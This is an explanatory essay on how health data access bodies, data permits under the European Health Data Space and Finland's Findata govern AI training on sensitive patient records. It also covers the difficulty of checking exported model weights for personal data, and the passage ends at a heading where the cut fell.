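# Access bodies, data permits and the training of AI on sensitive public data

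## What access bodies do, and why AI training is a hard case for them

An access body is a public, or publicly mandated, organisation that decides who may use a sensitive dataset, for what purpose and on what terms. Several countries run access bodies for health records, mostly so that researchers can study disease without taking away copies of patients' files. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now want to use these records as training data, so access bodies also decide which medical histories AI systems may be trained on.

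Suppose a company wants to build a model that predicts, from someone's medical history, which diseases they will develop over the next ten years. A few thousand files would not be enough, because the model needs a fair number of cases of a disease to learn what tends to come before the diagnosis. A disease that affects one person in ten thousand shows up about 500 times among five million patients.

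No single organisation has such histories ready to hand over. In the EU, doctors, nurses, laboratories and insurers each write part of the record, as Raj (2026) explains in *Understanding the European Health Data Space*. In the United Kingdom, hospitals, GP practices and laboratories hold most of their data separately, according to *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), an announcement from the government-backed Health Data Research Service (HDRS).

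Even a hospital group that had enough patients and liked the project could not simply send the company a copy of its records. Patients disclosed this information to get treated, and training a commercial model on it is secondary use, meaning use of records for something other than the care or service that produced them. Data protection law in the EU and the UK puts health data in a special category, which organisations may process only on listed grounds. The law also includes the principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation that collected data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Research gets some latitude under that principle, and a company can often present model development as research, so the principle alone does not settle whether the hospital may share the records. The stronger, practical objection is that once the company has a copy, the hospital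 has little means of checking whether the company keeps to the conditions in their contract.

People may still be recognisable in data after their names are removed. In a file that uses codes instead of names, one row might show twins born in March 2014, a broken wrist in August 2019 and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in 2022. A former colleague who remembers the twins and the broken wrist could probably find the row and learn about the diagnosis. Such data is de-identified, meaning that names and other direct identifiers have been deleted or replaced with codes. Because a person may still be recognisable, it usually remains personal data in law. EU law calls the coded version "pseudonymised". Data is anonymous if nobody can identify a person from it by any means reasonably likely to be used, and data protection law does not apply to anonymous data.

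The same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, released the guidelines for consultation in July 2026. In one example, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that contain nothing that directly identifies anyone. Whether the excerpts are personal data in the institute's hands depends on what the institute itself could do to identify people.

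Anonymising the records doesn't help the company much. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a legal commentary, points out that longer and more detailed records are more likely to be unique, and a disease-prediction model needs that detail. If the hospital blurs the dates and merges the diagnoses until no row stands out, it also removes the sequence of events that the company wanted.

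Access bodies deal with this by leaving the data where it is and bringing the user to it. The company applies, and if the body agrees, it issues a data permit, a decision that allows a named user to process specified data for a specified purpose and period. The company's staff then log in to a secure environment, a controlled computing system where approved users analyse data without taking it away. Such systems are also called trusted research environments, safe havens, secure data environments and, in EU law, secure processing environments. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual restrictions. The operator logs what users do, limits their computing power and stops them importing outside data without permission, because they would need such data to work out whose record is whose. Anything leaving the environment must first pass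 an output check, a review meant to stop personal data getting out. Patients may also have registered an opt-out beforehand, a choice to keep their records out of secondary use.

### The Five Safes

Most of these systems rest on a scheme that is older than the current health data laws and did not come from medicine. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces it to early 2003, when the board of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) received a proposal for a virtual research data centre where academics could analyse confidential data under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a framework of four headings: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. By 2008 the framework had a fifth heading, safe data, so that it could also describe files the ONS published openly. It was first known as the ONS security model, and the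 name "Five Safes" dates from the early 2010s, after a suggestion from a researcher in New Zealand.

The law was slow to follow. In 2002 access to the office's business data still fell under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, whose drafters had imagined the data being used only for aggregate tables, so research access took a great deal of legal negotiation. A 2007 act introduced the "approved researcher", and the Digital Economy Act 2017 provided for accreditation of projects, people, settings and outputs. In health research, the Scottish Health Informatics Project adopted the Five Safes framework in 2010, according to Ritchie in *The 'Five Safes'*, and Health Data Research UK, a research institute separate from HDRS, now presents it as the model for health data in its *Five Safe Framework*.

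Each heading stands for a question whose answer is a matter of degree. Ritchie compares the result to a good meal out, which a Michelin-starred restaurant and a greasy spoon can both provide despite differing in nearly everything. Green and Ritchie show how the same dataset might be shared under three quite different arrangements.

| Heading | Question | Open file on the internet | Licensed download | Secure facility |
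|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this use appropriate? | No control | Online application | Application with human review |
| People | Can the data holder trust the users? | No control | Licence terms | Compulsory training |
| Settings | Does the facility limit misuse? | No control | Online guidance | Isolated environment |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | No control | No control | Staff review every output by hand |
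| Data | How much risk lies in the data itself? | Full anonymisation | Reduced detail, such as little geography | Direct identifiers removed, little else |

The company with the disease-prediction project belongs in the last column, where the data keeps almost all its detail and the protection comes from the other four rows. If the output check fails, little in the data itself will prevent someone from recognising a patient.

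The Five Safes framework was designed with statistical results in mind. On its website, the outputs question is whether "the statistical results" are non-disclosive, meaning that they reveal nothing about an individual.

### What training produces

To train a model, a developer starts with a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers. A program feeds the early part of a patient's history into the function, which returns a prediction, such as a probability for each disease. The program compares the prediction with what happened next, calculates how much each number contributed to the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over millions of histories, usually many times, until the predictions stop improving. The final numbers, called the model weights, are saved in a file. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a powerful enough computer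 without access to the patient records.

None of this is much of a problem while the file stays inside the secure environment, as Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues pointed out early on in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (2021). It becomes a problem when the company asks to take the file out, which it must do for doctors elsewhere to use the model.

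Output checkers learned to do their job on tables and charts, and they have good rules for them. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) describes the main ones. Every cell in a table must reach a minimum count, so a table that shows one death from a rare cancer at a small hospital fails. Checkers also look for groups in which everybody has the same result, because a table showing that all the men over eighty at a clinic tested positive reveals each man's result, however many there are. For a regression, which fits a formula with a handful of coefficients, the number of records must usually exceed the number of coefficients by at least ten. A trained person can apply all these rules by reading the output.

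A checker cannot read a neural network the way they would read a table of statistics. Large models have billions of weights, and no row or column of them stands for a group of patients. Their size also allows them to memorise details of particular training records. Brännvall and colleagues explain that one trained model may hold little more than summary statistics do, while another may nearly duplicate its training data, and that a checker cannot tell which kind a model is by inspecting it.

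In 2021, Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 British secure environments and 6 elsewhere. They found no mature process for releasing models at any of them, only some manual checking that was probably inadequate. Preen and Smith still reported a shortage of tools and understanding in 2025. In November 2026, Brännvall and colleagues observed that the EDPB's draft guidelines call for testing but do not specify how to design a test or how far to trust its result.

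The Five Safes framework may still work for AI training. Green and Ritchie leave AI modelling out of their own account, as an operational use with different challenges, but they cite a 2022 review by Jefferson and others which concluded that AI models fit under the existing headings, with technical controls on disclosure belonging to safe outputs. That seems right, in that it still makes sense to ask whether a model is a safe output. However, the established way to check an output is for a careful person to read it, and that does not work for a model.

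Privacy aside, a model also differs from a table in how people can use it. They can do little with a published table beyond citing or misreading it. A model can keep producing predictions about new people for as long as somebody runs it, while the permit under which the company trained it names one purpose and an end date. As Brännvall and colleagues note, recipients can copy weights without limit and nobody can recall them. A company that keeps the weights and only answers queries can still shut the service down. This is why people worry about downstream reuse, which is the use of a trained model, or of something derived from it, by people or for purposes other than those the permit named. An insurer with a copy of the disease-prediction weights could score its applicants without seeing a hospital record, and a rule against using the records to set premiums does not obviously cover that.

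### Finland, the United Kingdom and the EHDS

Finland passed its Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data in 2019, and its permit authority, Findata, has been granting permits since 2020. The Finnish system is close to the one EU law will soon require of every member state.

The United Kingdom has no single access body. Secure facilities have developed one at a time since the ONS proposal of 2003, including Scotland's safe havens, the SAIL Databank in Wales and a set of regional environments in England. In 2025 the government added HDRS to widen researchers' access. The work in these facilities already includes AI. South West SDE's *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects* (2026) describes plans to link medical images with patient records in one of the English regional environments, for a project that uses automated image analysis to plan surgery.

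The European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU regulation, entered into force on 26 March 2025. Member states have until March 2027 to name their health data access bodies, which may grant access to data for purposes that include training AI systems. According to *Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space* (Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues, 2026), the rules on secondary use will not apply in full until 2029, and those for genetic data will not apply until 2031.

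Similar environments hold other kinds of sensitive public data. Britain's tax authority and the statistics offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway run research facilities along Five Safes lines, and Green and Ritchie add that England's Department for Education has also adopted the framework. A developer who wanted millions of tax or school records would go through much the same procedure. AI training has tested that procedure most in health, partly because the medical uses are so attractive and partly because developers have already tried it. England's first public controversy was over Foresight, a model trained on patient records. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential disputes the model's claimed success.

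Suppose the access body grants the company a permit for disease prediction only. The company trains its model inside the secure environment and asks to take the weights out. Can the access body enforce that restriction on what the model retains from the records, and on what the company, or anyone who later gets the weights, does with the model?

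## How a data permit is granted under the European Health Data Space, and what it binds

What an access body can enforce depends first on what it may write into a permit. The most detailed law on this is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which created the EHDS and covers the process from the application form to the deletion of the data. The article numbers in the official text differ from those in the drafts of 2022 to 2024.

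### The calendar

Nobody can apply for an EHDS permit yet. The regulation is in force, but its chapter on secondary use applies only from 26 March 2029, and only from 2031 for genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts. By 26 March 2027, member states must name their access bodies, and the European Commission must adopt templates for applications and permits, as well as technical requirements for secure environments. Parliament and the Council adopted these dates in February 2025, and a later amending law could change them.

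In late 2026 most of the work is still preparation. ICT&health's *EHDS*, an October 2026 article in the Dutch trade press, reports that the Commission has published three implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under the regulation. They cover the exchange of records across borders, the identification of patients and care professionals, and the description of datasets for research, but not the permit template. The article adds that the Netherlands still has important choices to make. According to *EU-Kommission*, a notice on the German research-data portal forschungsdaten.info, the Commission has also sought comments on draft technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national access bodies. Member states may make an existing public body their access body, so Finland, which already has Findata, starts well ahead of a country that must build one.

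The best guide to how access bodies will work comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health agencies write advice for them. Its guidelines are not binding and do not represent the Commission's position. *Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats* (Juuti, Amorim and colleagues, 2026) covers how applications are handled; Juuti works at Findata. *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) covers permitted and prohibited purposes.

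### The application

Suppose that in April 2029 a company applies to train a model that uses a patient's existing GP record to estimate their chance of having a stroke within five years. The company would sell the model to GP practices as a medical device. It asks for the hospital admissions, prescriptions, laboratory results and death records of two million people over 45, from 2012 to 2028. About 60,000 of them had a stroke in that time.

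Article 67 of the regulation requires the company to name the people who will work with the data, choose one or more of the permitted purposes, and explain in detail what it intends to do and who would benefit. The company must describe the records, including their sources and time range, and state whether it needs them in coded or anonymous form. It must also describe its safeguards against misuse, how long it needs the data, the tools and computing power required, and any datasets of its own it wants to bring into the secure environment. Because it wants coded records, it must explain how the work complies with EU data protection law. If national law requires an ethics assessment, the company must report on that too.

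The form that Juuti and colleagues describe requires more detail about the data. The company would have to justify the size of its study group, say whether it wants everyone who qualifies or a sample, explain how it will link records from different sources, and attach a summary of its research plan.

The access body must publish the application soon after it arrives, although Juuti and colleagues would let an applicant withhold the public summary until after the permit is granted if it would reveal trade secrets. Staff then do a deliberately shallow check that the application is complete. They confirm that attached files open and are not empty, and that the applicant has answered each question with something other than random text. They do not yet judge whether the plan is lawful or scientifically sound. If something is missing, the applicant has four weeks to supply it, and the body can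 reject an application that is still poor after a further request.

### The purpose test

The substantive assessment starts with the applicant's purpose. An access body may grant access only for the six purposes listed in Article 53. Three of these are open only to public bodies and others working on their behalf: protecting public and occupational health, policymaking and regulation, and official statistics. A company can rely on the other three, which are education in health and care, scientific research, and improving care by using the data of other patients.

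Training AI counts as scientific research. Article 53 gives as an example the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in "medical devices, in vitro diagnostic medical devices, AI systems and digital health applications". (In vitro diagnostic devices test samples such as blood.) The research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. It must also aim to benefit end-users such as patients and doctors. Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes privately funded work and the training of AI algorithms that could be used in healthcare.

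Andacheh and colleagues conclude that wanting to train a model is not enough to get the data, because the final version of the regulation no longer treats AI as a separate purpose. The applicant, whether a university or a business, has to show that the training is part of a project that qualifies as scientific research. A project can qualify even if it has a commercial interest. Useful evidence includes a study protocol, pre-registration, approval from an ethics committee, a competitive grant or a record of peer review.

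The stroke company could probably pass this test. In its protocol, it might propose to study whether ten years of blood pressure and cholesterol readings predict strokes better than the latest reading does, and explain how it will compare the two on patients whose records it kept out of training. Once doctors are using the model, the company could apply again for newer records to update it. Andacheh and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a company develops a prognostic tool as research and later updates it under the heading of improving care. They add that AI innovation cannot itself be the aim of an application under that heading.

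They acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as "scientific research". It is difficult to judge whether a project is science without also judging whether it is good science, and they leave open how far an access body should judge quality. They recommend bringing in outside scientific advisers where staff lack the expertise.

### Prohibited uses

Article 54 of the regulation prohibits certain uses of the data, whatever purpose the applicant has chosen. Users may not take decisions with it that harm a person or group and have legal, social, economic or similarly significant effects. The ban covers decisions about job offers, refusing people insurance or credit, and changing their premiums or loan conditions. Users also may not use the data for advertising or marketing, to develop harmful products such as illicit drugs, alcohol, tobacco and weapons, or addictive services, or for anything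 that conflicts with ethical provisions in national law.

Andacheh and colleagues advise access bodies to judge a project by its effect, not by how the applicant describes it. If an online gambling operator asks for addiction data to "better understand user engagement", the body should refuse, because the results would help the operator keep people gambling. A company that uses similar modelling to develop a regulated treatment for gambling addiction can have a permit.

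Their warning signs also include risk-scoring tools with consequences for individuals, and AI systems that make binding clinical decisions without human oversight. The stroke model is plainly a tool of the first kind, since doctors would have no use for a score that didn't affect patients. So the access body has to find out what the consequences are. It should be enough for the company to explain that a doctor sees the score and then discusses blood pressure treatment with the patient.

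### Two borderline applications

Suppose a software company already sells an AI assistant that drafts hospital letters. It requests five million discharge letters to train the assistant further, and its plan is mostly a promise that the drafts will improve. Andacheh and colleagues describe training an existing AI system with minimal research as a borderline case. If the company relies on scientific research as its purpose, the access body would have to ask for a protocol with a research question and a method, and refuse the request if the company doesn't provide one.

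The company could instead rely on the purpose of improving care, and in some countries the access body may suggest this itself. The company would then need to show a direct use in healthcare, for example through an agreement with a hospital group to adopt the assistant and measure the time doctors save. The application looks acceptable with such an agreement and probably fails without one. Yet the company would train the model on the same letters either way, and the model would be just as likely to memorise some of them.

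The other application comes from a prevention company that belongs to a life insurance group. Its plan is almost the same as the stroke applicant's, except that policyholders would see their score in an app, and those with a low score would pay a lower premium. That version should fail, since a discount for people with a low score means less favourable terms for everybody else. The company then reapplies without the discount and promises that the scores will never leave the app.

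On paper, the project is lawful and hardly differs from the one the access body has just approved. Andacheh and colleagues recommend that the body consider who the applicant is, who funds the work and what kinds of decisions the project involves. In the context of harmful products, they also recommend asking whether the data could be repurposed within a corporate group, but they warn that an applicant's identity alone should not decide the matter. The body must issue a permit if the application meets the legal criteria, so it cannot refuse merely out of unease. However, it could reasonably find the safeguards against misuse insufficient unless the company accepts a condition that neither the scores nor the model will go to the parent group.

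Even with that condition, it is unclear how far the insurance ban extends. Article 54 prohibits processing permit data for certain purposes, so it covers a company that trains a model on the data to set premiums. It does not clearly cover an insurer that acquires a model built for prevention and uses it to score customers without seeing the records. Andacheh and colleagues read the marketing ban broadly, treating later promotional reuse as a breach even if the data is anonymous or aggregated. If regulators and courts took the same view of insurance, the ban might cover the insurer's use of the model.

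### Why coded data, and how much of it

Anonymous data is the default under Article 66 of the regulation, and the access body may provide coded data only if the applicant has shown that anonymous data is not enough for its purpose. Like any developer of a disease-prediction model, the stroke company can argue that anonymising the records would destroy the order of events its model learns from. If the body agrees, it supplies the records with codes in place of names. Only the body, or a trusted third party, holds the information linking the codes to people.

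The data must also be limited to what the purpose requires, which is harder to judge for training than for an ordinary study. An epidemiologist who wants to know whether a drug raises the risk of stroke can calculate in advance roughly how many patients the study needs. A developer can nearly always argue that more patients and more variables would make the model slightly more accurate. The body can question the request, for instance by asking what psychiatric diagnoses add to a stroke prediction, or why 500,000 people would not be enough. But the regulation contains no measure of when a model has had enough data, and the applicant will usually know more than the body about how much the model needs.

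### From decision to deletion

Besides purpose and necessity, the body checks that the processing is lawful under data protection law, that the applicant has the right expertise and that its safeguards are adequate. It must also consider risks to national security, which Juuti and colleagues take to include whether the applicant has ties to foreign governments or defence contractors. The body must grant the permit if the application meets every requirement and refuse it otherwise. A refused applicant is told why and may apply again.

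The table gives the time limits that the regulation sets for the stroke company.

| Step | Normal limit | With the extension |
|---|---|---|
| The body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals and other holders deliver the records to the body | 3 months | 6 months |
| The body makes the records available in the secure environment | 2 months | Longer, if the body specifies it |

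The company could therefore expect to wait about eight months for its data, or fourteen if both extensions apply, and possibly longer. If it also wanted records from another country, it could request both sets of data in a single application, but the access body there would make its own decision and could recognise the first body's permit.

The permit lists the data, the people who may use it, the tools available to them, the fees and the duration. It must also describe the purpose in detail. It may include "any specific conditions", which an access body could use to set rules for the model itself, for example by requiring the company to use it only to predict strokes or never to share the weights. Article 68 does not mention models or require a body to set such conditions.

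The permit binds the company and the staff it names. They may not share the data with anyone else or try to identify patients, and they face fines if they do. If the company's plans change in a way the permit does not cover, it has to request an amendment. In data protection terms, the company is the controller, the party responsible for what happens to the data in the secure environment. The access body is its processor, which is slightly odd because the access body is also supposed to supervise the company.

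A permit can last up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more, so a permit issued in July 2029 could run until July 2049. The body must delete the records from the secure environment within six months of expiry, but no such deadline applies to a model already taken out of the environment. At the company's request, the body may keep the formula that produced the dataset.

The company also has to publish its results within 18 months of finishing its work on the data, unless the access body allows more time. Article 61 refers to the "results or output" of secondary use, which, read literally, might include the model's weights. Publishing those would give away the company's product, which is unlikely to be the intention. The recitals refer to scientific publications and plain-language summaries, and an access body would probably accept those.

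### What may leave the secure environment

The access body reviews each request by the company to take something out. Under Article 73 of the regulation, the company may download only non-personal data, including anonymous statistics, and under Article 61 its published results may contain only anonymous data. Neither article mentions a trained model.

An access body that receives a request to export the stroke model's weights has to interpret the rule. It could reason that its review covers only the "electronic health data included in a download request", and that the company may take the weights out, as it might a piece of software, because they are not health data. Or it could reason that weights contain personal data if someone could recover patients' details from them, and keep them inside until the company shows that they contain no such data.

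The second reading seems better. Under recital 77, users should be able to download only data "which do not contain any personal electronic health data", and the secure environment would not serve its purpose if a company could carry patients' details out inside a model. But applying this reading would require a reliable way to find out what a model has retained, which the regulation does not provide. The Commission could address this in the technical requirements due by March 2027, which must cover confidentiality and data protection.

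### The case for a single gate, and the objection

Without this procedure, each hospital negotiates its own contracts, so a large company with a legal department obtains records that a university group or a start-up cannot. A hospital may demand co-authorship or a high fee, and the patients may never hear about the arrangement.

Under the regulation, data holders must supply the data once the access body issues a permit, and every applicant faces the same criteria. The body may give public institutions priority over companies but may not favour domestic applicants over others in the same category. It must publish applications and, within 30 working days of a decision, the permit or refusal with reasons. It also publishes results and any measures against users who break the rules, and every two years it reports how many AI applications and other digital products have come from the data. A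 patient or journalist could find out that the stroke company has the records and what it promised to do with them. The company has duties in law as well as under a contract that a hospital might lack the money to enforce.

*The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, adds an economic forecast about a system that has not yet opened. It argues that making data easier to find and providing controlled access to it could make Europe a leader in health data and support AI innovation.

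Juuti and colleagues note that the EHDS leaves existing mechanisms and contracts for getting health data in place. A company that failed the purpose test could still approach a hospital directly under ordinary data protection law, and its contract would not appear in the EHDS record.

The more serious objection is that an access body judges documents, which cannot show what an applicant will build. Andacheh and colleagues largely concede this. They expect that most applicants planning a harmful or discriminatory use will not mention it, and that the body may learn of it only from later monitoring, the public or the press, after people have been harmed. One remedy they suggest is a binding declaration that the applicant will not use the data for prohibited purposes. This would strengthen a later case against an applicant who had lied, but it would not help the body detect the lie.

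With AI, the problem arises even when the applicant is honest, because developers often do not know at the start what they will end up with. The stroke company might discover in its second year that its model also predicts dementia fairly well. It would then need to amend its permit before pursuing the dementia work, but the access body might struggle to tell from the activity logs that the work had changed.

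The application puts on public record what the company said it would do, and the access body can compare this with what happens in the secure environment. The body can also demand information, withdraw the permit and stop the processing. These powers are a good safeguard while the model stays inside the environment. When the company asks to export the weights, the body has a finished model to examine for the first time, and it could check whether this is the model described in the permit. But Article 73 only requires it to review whether the download contains personal data. The body may also use its general power to check compliance, though its authority to do so would be clearer if it had made export conditional on such a check when it issued the permit, perhaps years earlier.

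## What Finland's permit authority has shown since 2020

Findata's first six years offer the best evidence of how permits work in practice. Before the Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data (552/2019) came into force on 1 May 2019, researchers who needed records from several registers often had to deal with several authorities, each applying different rules, according to *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi sosiaali- ja terveystietojen toissijaisesta käytöstä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025), the Finnish Government's bill to reform the Act. A month later, in *Laki sosiaali- ja terveystietojen toissijaisesta käytöstä (toisiolaki)*, a report for the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, Alkula, Seppälä and colleagues (2019) promised quicker permits with less paperwork and called the Act unique in the world.

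### When one permit replaces several

The Act, *Laki sosiaali- ja terveystietojen toissijaisesta käytöstä* (Finlex, 2019), makes Findata responsible for applications that concern more than one public data holder, any private clinic, or Kanta, the national system for patient records. A hospital could still decide on applications that concerned only its own records. Findata is administratively part of the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare (THL), which holds some of the most popular registers. To keep the two apart, the Act makes Findata an independent unit with its own director, whom the ministry appoints.

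If the stroke company had applied in Finland in 2024, a single application to Findata would have covered hospital admissions held by THL, prescriptions held by Kela (the social insurance institution), and causes of death held by Statistics Finland. After granting a permit, Findata collects the records from each holder, links them by person, leaves out people who have objected, and replaces names and other identifiers with codes.

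The Act requires a different set of codes for each project that receives coded data, so a user with datasets from two projects cannot match them by code. The authority that granted the permit keeps the key and can use it to produce the same dataset again. Each permit also has its own workspace, and researchers cannot combine datasets from different permits, according to *The Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*, a University of Eastern Finland staff guide. An AI developer therefore cannot build a large training set by combining data from several small permits.

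### Kapseli and the other environments

The company would normally have worked in Kapseli, Findata's own secure environment. Kapseli is a private cloud run by CSC, a computing centre owned by the Finnish state and universities. Applicants who prefer another environment must explain why they need it.

Any other environment must be as secure as Findata's own. Its operator hires an approved assessor, who checks it against Findata's regulation and issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The national supervisor, which was Valvira until 2026, keeps a public register of these environments. It may inspect them and stop their use until the operator fixes any defects. Helsinki University Hospital (HUS) obtained its certificate on 18 February 2022 and was added to the register three weeks later, according to HUS's *Data services price list* (2024). By 2025 there were ten such environments,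 including Kapseli, all in Finland.

Kapseli suits statisticians better than AI developers. The University of Eastern Finland warns researchers that Findata's service does not support high-performance computing, and that they cannot combine its data with medical images, genomic data or signals such as heart traces. The stroke company could probably train a small model there on diagnosis codes and blood pressure readings. To add brain scans, it would have to go elsewhere and justify the choice in its application. Other countries may have the same problem. If an access body equips its environment mainly for statistics, AI training will happen in environments run by others, and the access body will depend on those operators' logs and staff to know what users are doing.

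### Research or innovation

The Act lists scientific research and "development and innovation" as separate purposes. It defines the latter as using the records to create new or significantly improved products, processes or services. The stroke company's work fits that definition rather well, but the definition is misleading for AI developers.

Section 37 of the Act allows only aggregated statistics for development and innovation that is not also scientific research. Findata produces the statistics, and the development or innovation must serve public health, social security, better services or people's health and rights. Patients do not have to consent, because the section overrides the duty of confidentiality and no outside party receives a record about an individual. The company could learn how many men aged 60 to 64 with high blood pressure had a stroke within five years, but not the order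 in which their illnesses came, so it could not train its model.

Individual records are available for scientific research under section 38, so an AI developer must apply as a researcher, with a research plan, much as it will under the EHDS. Companies can apply. Business Tampere's guide for firms, *Opas hyvinvointi- ja terveysdatan hyödyntämiseen TKI-toiminnassa*, explains that they use the registers to develop better methods or to prove the value of finished products, but may not use them for marketing. Patients' consent is not generally required, but if a data holder collected the records with consent, section 43 limits the permit to uses that the consent covers.

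Finland drew this line more sharply than the EU later did. Unlike the EHDS, Section 38 does not mention training algorithms, and Finland has no separate route to coded records for improving care. Such a project would count as development and innovation unless it were research. Without a research question, the company with the letter-drafting assistant would have received only tables from Findata. The Finnish rule gives developers a strong reason to present product development as research, and Findata has to judge whether it is.

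The government's first bill would have let applicants receive anonymised individual records outside a secure environment. According to the Finnish Government, Parliament's social affairs and health committee objected that people might one day reverse the anonymisation with better techniques or by combining datasets. Parliament therefore kept even anonymised records inside the secure environment and allowed only aggregated statistics to leave in answer to a request. The committee's objection was about datasets, but it applies equally to a trained model, which someone can attack years after its release with methods that did not exist when a checker approved it.

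### Numbers, waiting times and prices

Findata received 411 applications in its first year and made 265 decisions, giving priority to requests about Covid-19. It could not meet the statutory time limits at first, but six years on it decides most applications in time.

Findata granted 113 new permits in 2024. They covered the records of more than four data holders on average, and one covered 23. The clearest benefit of the central permit is that it may save researchers from having to write to every data holder separately. The Finnish Government also credits Findata with making permit practice more uniform, publishing guidance and making Finnish registers better known abroad.

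The median permit decision took 82 days, and the fastest took ten. On average, Findata had the file for about a third of that time and spent the rest waiting for the applicant or the data holders to supply information. Finland's median would fall just within the EHDS's three-month limit, although that period starts only when the application is complete.

After the permit decision, data holders still have to deliver the data. The University of Eastern Finland tells researchers to expect this to take another three to six months, and to allow six to twelve months in all before they can start their analysis.

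Findata also approved 183 changes to existing permits in 2024, far more than the number of new permits. The median time was six days. Most changes were presumably small, such as adding a researcher or extending the permit. The speed is encouraging for AI projects because their plans tend to change, as when the stroke company discovers that its model also predicts dementia. A developer is more likely to report such a change if the answer comes within a week, but it is unclear whether Findata would approve a new purpose that quickly.

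The bill does not give the number of applications Findata refused. It also does not show how many of the projects trained an AI model, because it sorts permits by data holder, not by method.

The university guide lists charges of €800 to €3,000 for a decision on an ordinary project, €115 for each hour Findata spends preparing the data, and at least €141 a month for its Kapseli environment. It also advises researchers to set aside at least €5,000 for unforeseen costs. The data holders' charges for extracting the records are usually the largest item, making up about 73% of what permit holders pay for decisions and data. The other 27% or so covers Findata's own work. At those proportions, a project that pays Findata €5,000 for the decision and data preparation pays the data holders about €13,500, and three years in Kapseli add at least €5,000.

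The holders' prices vary widely, partly because some regions have outsourced the work, so applicants struggle to predict the bill. A company developing a medical device can absorb such costs, but a hospital doctor without a grant may have to give up the study. If other countries copy Finland's fee structure, their systems may serve AI companies better than the academics who used the registers before.

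### What researchers complained about

In April 2021 the chief medical directors of Finland's university hospitals petitioned Parliament to change the Act. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys from 2021. The paper's authors include several hospital researchers and a lawyer. In one survey, of 430 doctors, 79% found the permit process more complex than before, 64% reported higher costs and 55% reported delays. These problems had kept 42% from starting a study. The ministry commissioned the other survey, in which 260 respondents said that the Act had simplified neither applications nor the linking of registers.

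Both surveys date from a time when Findata was still working through its backlog, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. Brück and colleagues therefore also asked all five university hospitals how many new permits for registry research they had granted, and added those from Findata. They extended the trend from 2015–2019 to 2023, leaving out one hospital that had no early figures. The trend predicted 587 permits in 2023. The hospitals granted 234, and the researchers credited Findata with about 78 more, which leaves a shortfall of 47%.

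The true shortfall is probably smaller. Each Findata permit covered 2.2 to 2.6 university hospitals on average, and one of the paper's charts multiplies by that number to make the years comparable. The shortfall calculation does not seem to include this adjustment, which would have reduced the figure to roughly 26 to 31%. The paper acknowledges that researchers may also have responded to the paperwork by applying for fewer, larger permits, and that it had no other country for comparison. But permits for other kinds of medical research did not fall at the same time, which supports the paper's view that the Act was to blame.

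A ministry survey, by contrast, found that data holders, including the regions that run the hospitals, granted slightly more permits of their own in 2023 than in 2019. The ministry warns that these figures are imprecise because not every holder records its permits systematically. The hospital counts look more reliable for hospitals, and together the figures suggest that registry research declined, but by less than half.

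Evidence that studies moved abroad is thinner. Brück and colleagues do not count such studies, but the Act clearly made international work harder. Coded records could go only to certified environments, all of which were in Finland. Foreign researchers could log in remotely, but a study that pooled registers from several countries had to bring all the data to Finland. The Finnish Government thought foreign partners were unlikely to agree to that. This would rule out most attempts by AI developers to collect Nordic records in one place and train a model on them.

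Findata responded to the delays by asking applicants to talk to the data holders before applying. The holders know what their registers contain, so an early conversation can prevent a request for data that does not exist or that the project does not need. Some applicants complained that this undid the promise of a single point of contact. Both sides have a point, because a central body can issue one decision but cannot know 23 registers as well as the people who run them, or make an understaffed hospital extract data faster.

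### The reform of 2026

The government consulted on changes in spring 2025 and received 99 responses. It proposed that most of the amendments take effect on 1 May 2026, and the reform came into force that year. The table lists the main changes, as the University of Eastern Finland describes them.

| | Before the reform | Since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Records from several public holders | Findata decides | The applicant chooses between Findata and separate applications |
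| Gathering and linking records from several holders | Mainly Findata | Findata or other organisations under the Act |
| Coded records | Certified environments only | Certified environments as a rule; Findata may allow another secure one |
| Anonymised individual records | Certified environments only | Other secure environments possible |
| Register data in clinical research | Unclear in part | Outside the Act |

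Findata may allow coded records to be used in another environment only if the risks to national security and to the data are minimal, a Finnish research organisation takes part, and the data is adequately protected. Even after the reform, development and innovation projects receive only statistics, not individual records.

Finland has loosened its central permit just as the EU prepares to require access bodies in every member state. Researchers can still file a single application, but they can now also ask each data holder separately, as they did before. That seems a sensible response to the complaints, since a researcher who needs data from two cooperative hospitals may not need Findata. But more organisations will link records, and some data will sit in environments outside the certification scheme, which makes it harder to know where people are training AI on Finnish health records. The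 government expects to revise the Act again when it adapts Finnish law to the EHDS.

### Taking a trained model out

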